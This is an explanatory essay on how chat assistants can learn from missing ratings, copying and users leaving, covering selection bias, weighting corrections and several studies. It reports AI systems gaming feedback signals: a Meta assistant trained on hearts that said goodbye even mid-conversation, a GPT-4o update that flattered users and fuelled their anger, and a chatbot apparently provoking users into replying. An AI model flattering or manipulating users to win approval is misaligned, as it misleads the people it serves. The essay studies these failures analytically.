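Users of chat assistants rarely click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, so almost all of them are inactive trainers. A user who gives no rating may have studied the answer, skimmed it or closed the window, whereas a supervisor who leaves a robot alone has usually at least been watching it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users give a heart to about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) puts the share of replies that get any explicit feedback in commercial systems at 0.5% to 5%.

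### What one unrated reply is worth

In an invented example, 1% of satisfied users click approval, 3% of dissatisfied users click disapproval, and nobody clicks the wrong button. Satisfied users are then silent 99% of the time and dissatisfied users 97%, so the likelihood ratio of silence is 0.99 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.02. If 80% of replies satisfy the user, an unrated reply has an 80.3% chance of having done so.

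About 113 readers would have to independently leave the same reply unrated to reach a ratio of 10, but most chat replies have only one reader.

With the two click rates swapped, the ratio would be 0.98, and silence would count very slightly against the reply.

### Why ignoring the silent users isn't neutral

Ignoring missing ratings makes almost no difference when judging a single reply, but it causes problems when a company averages the ratings it did receive to measure how good its assistant is.

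Of 10,000 replies in the example above, 8,000 satisfy their readers and 2,000 don't. The satisfied users click approval 80 times and the dissatisfied users click disapproval 60 times, so approval makes up only 57% of the clicks even though 80% of the replies are satisfactory. Both groups are silent almost equally often, but dissatisfied users are three times as likely to click, so their views count for more in the average.

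Morandi and Viswanathan cite an example of this selection bias from a commercial system, where 34% of the feedback was positive but the estimated quality after correction was 83%. The 83% figure comes from an earlier description of their own method, so it shows how large a correction can be but doesn't confirm that the correction was right.

The bias needn't always make an assistant look worse. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude, warns that because people choose whether to rate, the ratings may over-represent both very good and very bad conversations. It advises against comparing rates in this data with rates in ordinary traffic, but treats trends over time as informative. Relying on trends is reasonable only if rating habits stay the same. In the invented example, if the share of dissatisfied users who click fell from 3% to 2%, approval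 would rise from 57% to 67% of the clicks even if the replies were no better.

### Weighting by the chance of a rating

The standard correction is inverse probability weighting, in which each rating counts for 1 ÷ p replies, where p is the probability that a reply of that kind gets a rating. Suppose an assistant gives 9,000 replies about recipes and 1,000 about programming:

| Topic | Replies | Satisfactory | Chance of a rating | Approvals | Disapprovals |
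|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 9,000 | 90% | 1% | 81 | 9 |
| Programming | 1,000 | 50% | 10% | 50 | 50 |

Of the 190 ratings, 131 (69%) are approvals. Weighting counts each recipe rating as 100 replies and each programming rating as 10. The approvals then represent 8,100 + 500 = 8,600 of 10,000 replies, or 86%, which is the correct figure.

This works because the example makes satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to rate within each topic. In symbols, the assumption is

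P(rated | satisfied, topic) = P(rated | dissatisfied, topic)

Every topic must also have some chance of getting a rating, since weighting can't correct for a topic that nobody rates. When that chance, p, is as low as 0.1%, one click represents 1,000 replies, so a few stray clicks can change the estimate a lot.

The assumption fails in the first example, where dissatisfied users click three times as often as satisfied ones. That example has only one topic, with 140 ratings for 10,000 replies, so every click gets the same weight, 1 ÷ 0.014, and the estimate stays at 57%.

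Morandi and Viswanathan measured how much this matters. They took 20,000 replies to 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 has scored each reply, and counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory. A program grouped the prompts by topic, and they discarded the roughly half that fitted no group. Then they hid the scores and simulated users. In each topic, between 2% and 12% of satisfied users gave a rating, and dissatisfied users were more likely to give one by a factor that varied from topic to topic. The true share of satisfactory replies was 62.5%. These are the errors, in percentage points, for different upper limits on that factor:

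| Dissatisfied users rate up to | Plain average | Weighting by topic | Model with assumptions about who rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time as often | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 times as often | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 times as often | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 times as often | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Weighting removes nearly all of the error when only the topic affects who rates, but just a third of it when dissatisfaction can make a rating ten times as likely.

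The model in the last column starts by assuming that about 7% of satisfied users rate and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. It allows both figures to vary by topic. Its estimates are much closer in the last three rows, but they are imprecise. In the third row, its 95% interval runs from 38% to 72%. The test also favored the model, because 7% is exactly the middle of the range from which the simulation drew its rating rates.

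A company can't read the two assumed figures off its feedback records, contrary to what Morandi and Viswanathan argue. The records show how many clicks of each kind arrived, but not how many users were satisfied or dissatisfied. The 80 approvals and 60 disapprovals in the invented example would result if 20% of users were dissatisfied and clicked three times as often as the others, but also if 43% were dissatisfied and everyone clicked 1.4% of the time. To tell these cases apart, the company needs data other than clicks, such as a survey of a random sample of users that gets answers from people who would never have rated on their own.

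### Replies that nobody copied

Companies also use feedback to train their assistants, usually through a reward model, a program that learns to predict how much people will like a reply. The assistant then learns to write replies that score highly. Users rarely click to rate a reply, which makes it appealing to learn from things they do anyway, such as copying an answer.

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write that a user copies a reply only if they like it and are inclined to act on it. This gives four kinds of user, satisfied or dissatisfied and active or passive, and only those who are both satisfied and active copy anything. The other three kinds look identical in the records.

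Because a dissatisfied user never copies in this model, the likelihood ratio of not copying is 1 − t, where t is the chance that a satisfied user copies. The ratio varies with the kind of conversation, since people paste facts into documents but seldom copy small talk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that satisfied users copy 60% of factual answers and 2% of chatty ones, and that 70% of both kinds are satisfactory. An uncopied factual answer then has a 48% chance of being satisfactory, and an uncopied chatty one has a chance of just under 70%.

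Wang and colleagues train two predictors together, one for whether a reply satisfies the user and one for whether the user is inclined to act. For each uncopied reply, they use the current predictions to compute the probabilities of the three possible kinds of user. They use these probabilities as labels in the next update of both predictors, much as I-SABL alternates between estimating the trainer's habits and estimating the right policy.

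They tested the method on three datasets that contain explicit judgements, which they hid after simulating who would copy what. The figures below are R² values, where 1 means perfect prediction of the hidden judgements and 0 means no better than always predicting the average:

| Treatment of an uncopied reply | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
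| Bad, with inverse probability weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Possibly good, without learning who is inclined to act | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Possibly good, learning who is inclined to act | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Treating silence as disapproval did the most harm when few satisfied users copied replies. On UltraFeedback, the full method outperformed this approach by about 0.65 when 10% of satisfied users copied replies and 0.10 when 90% did. Weighting alone hardly helped because it still initially treated every uncopied reply as bad.

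How the reward models treated silence also affected the assistants trained with them. On HarmBench, a test that uses harmful requests, a version of Qwen2.5 scored 0.84 for safety when its reward model had treated silence as "bad" and 0.93 with the full method. Wang and colleagues don't give the assistant's score before this training, so the comparison shows that the treatment of silence matters but doesn't show whether learning from silence is better than ignoring it.

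Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of the kinds of user are correct, but data on copying alone can't establish those probabilities. For example, if 40% of users copy a certain kind of answer, it may satisfy 80% of users, half of whom copy it, or it may satisfy 50%, four in five of whom copy it. The method did well in simulation, so something in the set-up must have helped it tell these cases apart. Perhaps it was the underlying language model, which other researchers had already trained to predict preferences. It is still an open question whether the method would tell the cases apart for real users.

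### An assistant that learned to say goodbye

Han and colleagues used feedback from real users, labelling a message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. They trained a reward model on a million examples from Meta AI, selected so that 10% had hearts.

A single missing heart is very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.999. But the training data contained 900,000 missing hearts and 100,000 hearts, and together these showed which kinds of message get more hearts. The reward model predicted this accurately, in that across ten versions of the assistant, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts.

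The reward model predicts the chance that a user will give a heart, which depends on both the user's satisfaction and their inclination to click. People tend to give hearts when a conversation is ending warmly. They seldom give one when the assistant refuses a request, even if it was right to refuse, so the reward model penalised some proper refusals.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the assistant, giving the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. They assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each:

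| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Training on the hearts increased them by 9.7% in one version and 28% in another. Safety scores fell in both versions, and both asked about half as many follow-up questions. The third version sometimes said goodbye in every message, even to users who were still writing.

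The farewells probably explain little of the increase. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. If that still held, the extra farewells would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Han and colleagues attribute most of the change to a more cheerful tone, and the largest increases came in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat.

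It's harder to say whether users were more satisfied. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A heart rate 10 percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of returning. But friendly people may both give more hearts and return more often, so this doesn't show that an assistant that attracts more hearts will keep more users.

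In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened its main reward signal and that the ratings probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. The update had looked good in a trial with a small number of users, but OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after releasing it.

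OpenAI doesn't report what it did with unrated replies, so we can't tell how much selection bias contributed. Weighting might not have prevented the problem. At best, it estimates how all users would have rated the replies, and if most people enjoy flattery, flattering replies would still score well even with a perfect correction.

### When the user stops writing

Users also withhold a response when they leave, which, unlike a missing click, happens in every conversation. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested leaving as a training signal, using conversations with Meta's social chatbot BlenderBot. The data contained 3.1 million messages from the bot and as many from users. One signal, called "replied", labelled a bot message good if the user wrote again and bad if the user quit. Others depended on what the user wrote next,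 such as whether it was long or joyful.

For each signal, Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the label. The chatbot then wrote 20 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. Paid raters compared these replies with those of the ordinary chatbot, and a language model checked them for unwanted behaviour:

| Signal | Lead in raters' preferences | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
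|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User writes again | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Next message has at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Next message is joyful and has at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

The "replied" signal, which relied on silence alone, didn't improve the chatbot, while two signals that used the content of the next message improved it significantly. "Replied" also produced the most controversial replies, and Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot was provoking users into answering again. That may be right, but with 200 replies per row, the increase from 34 controversial replies to 49 is, by a rough calculation, just short of statistically significant, and the increase in unfriendly replies could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the joy signal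 reduced controversial replies.

Part of the trouble is that it is hard to predict from the bot's last message whether a user will leave. The "replied" classifier was right 67.8% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. It also gave the ordinary chatbot's replies an average score of 0.957 out of 1, which left little room for choosing better ones. Pang and colleagues also tried counting all of the user's later messages, but dropped the idea because no classifier reached 60% accuracy.

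In the two Meta studies, training on hearts produced an assistant that closed conversations and asked fewer questions, whereas choosing replies that would keep users writing produced a chatbot that asked for information more often. The end of a conversation was associated with approval in the first system, although researchers had assumed that it meant disapproval in the second.

Leaving without a rating can be a sign of a good response or a bad one, because people leave for different reasons. In an invented example, 70% of users leave after a good answer to a factual question and 35% after a bad one, since many of the others try again. The likelihood ratio is 2, so leaving suggests that the answer was good. If 5% of users leave a social chat after a good message and 10% after a dull one, the ratio is 0.5, and leaving suggests that the message was dull. An assistant used for both purposes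 therefore can't treat leaving as the same signal in every conversation.

Continuing the conversation isn't a reliable sign of approval either. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday exchanges with GPT models. The second user message contained feedback on the assistant's reply in 30 of the conversations, as did 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth onward. Praise was rare, and most of the feedback was corrections, rewordings and requests for something missing. A classifier trained to treat any reply as approval would therefore have labelled many unsatisfactory answers good.

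Liu and colleagues' figures can't show whether users who leave are satisfied or dissatisfied, because the sample excludes everyone who left after one answer. Researchers could find out by asking a random sample of users, just after an answer, whether it had helped, and then recording who wrote again and who left. From this they could directly calculate the likelihood ratio of leaving, separately for factual questions and for chat.
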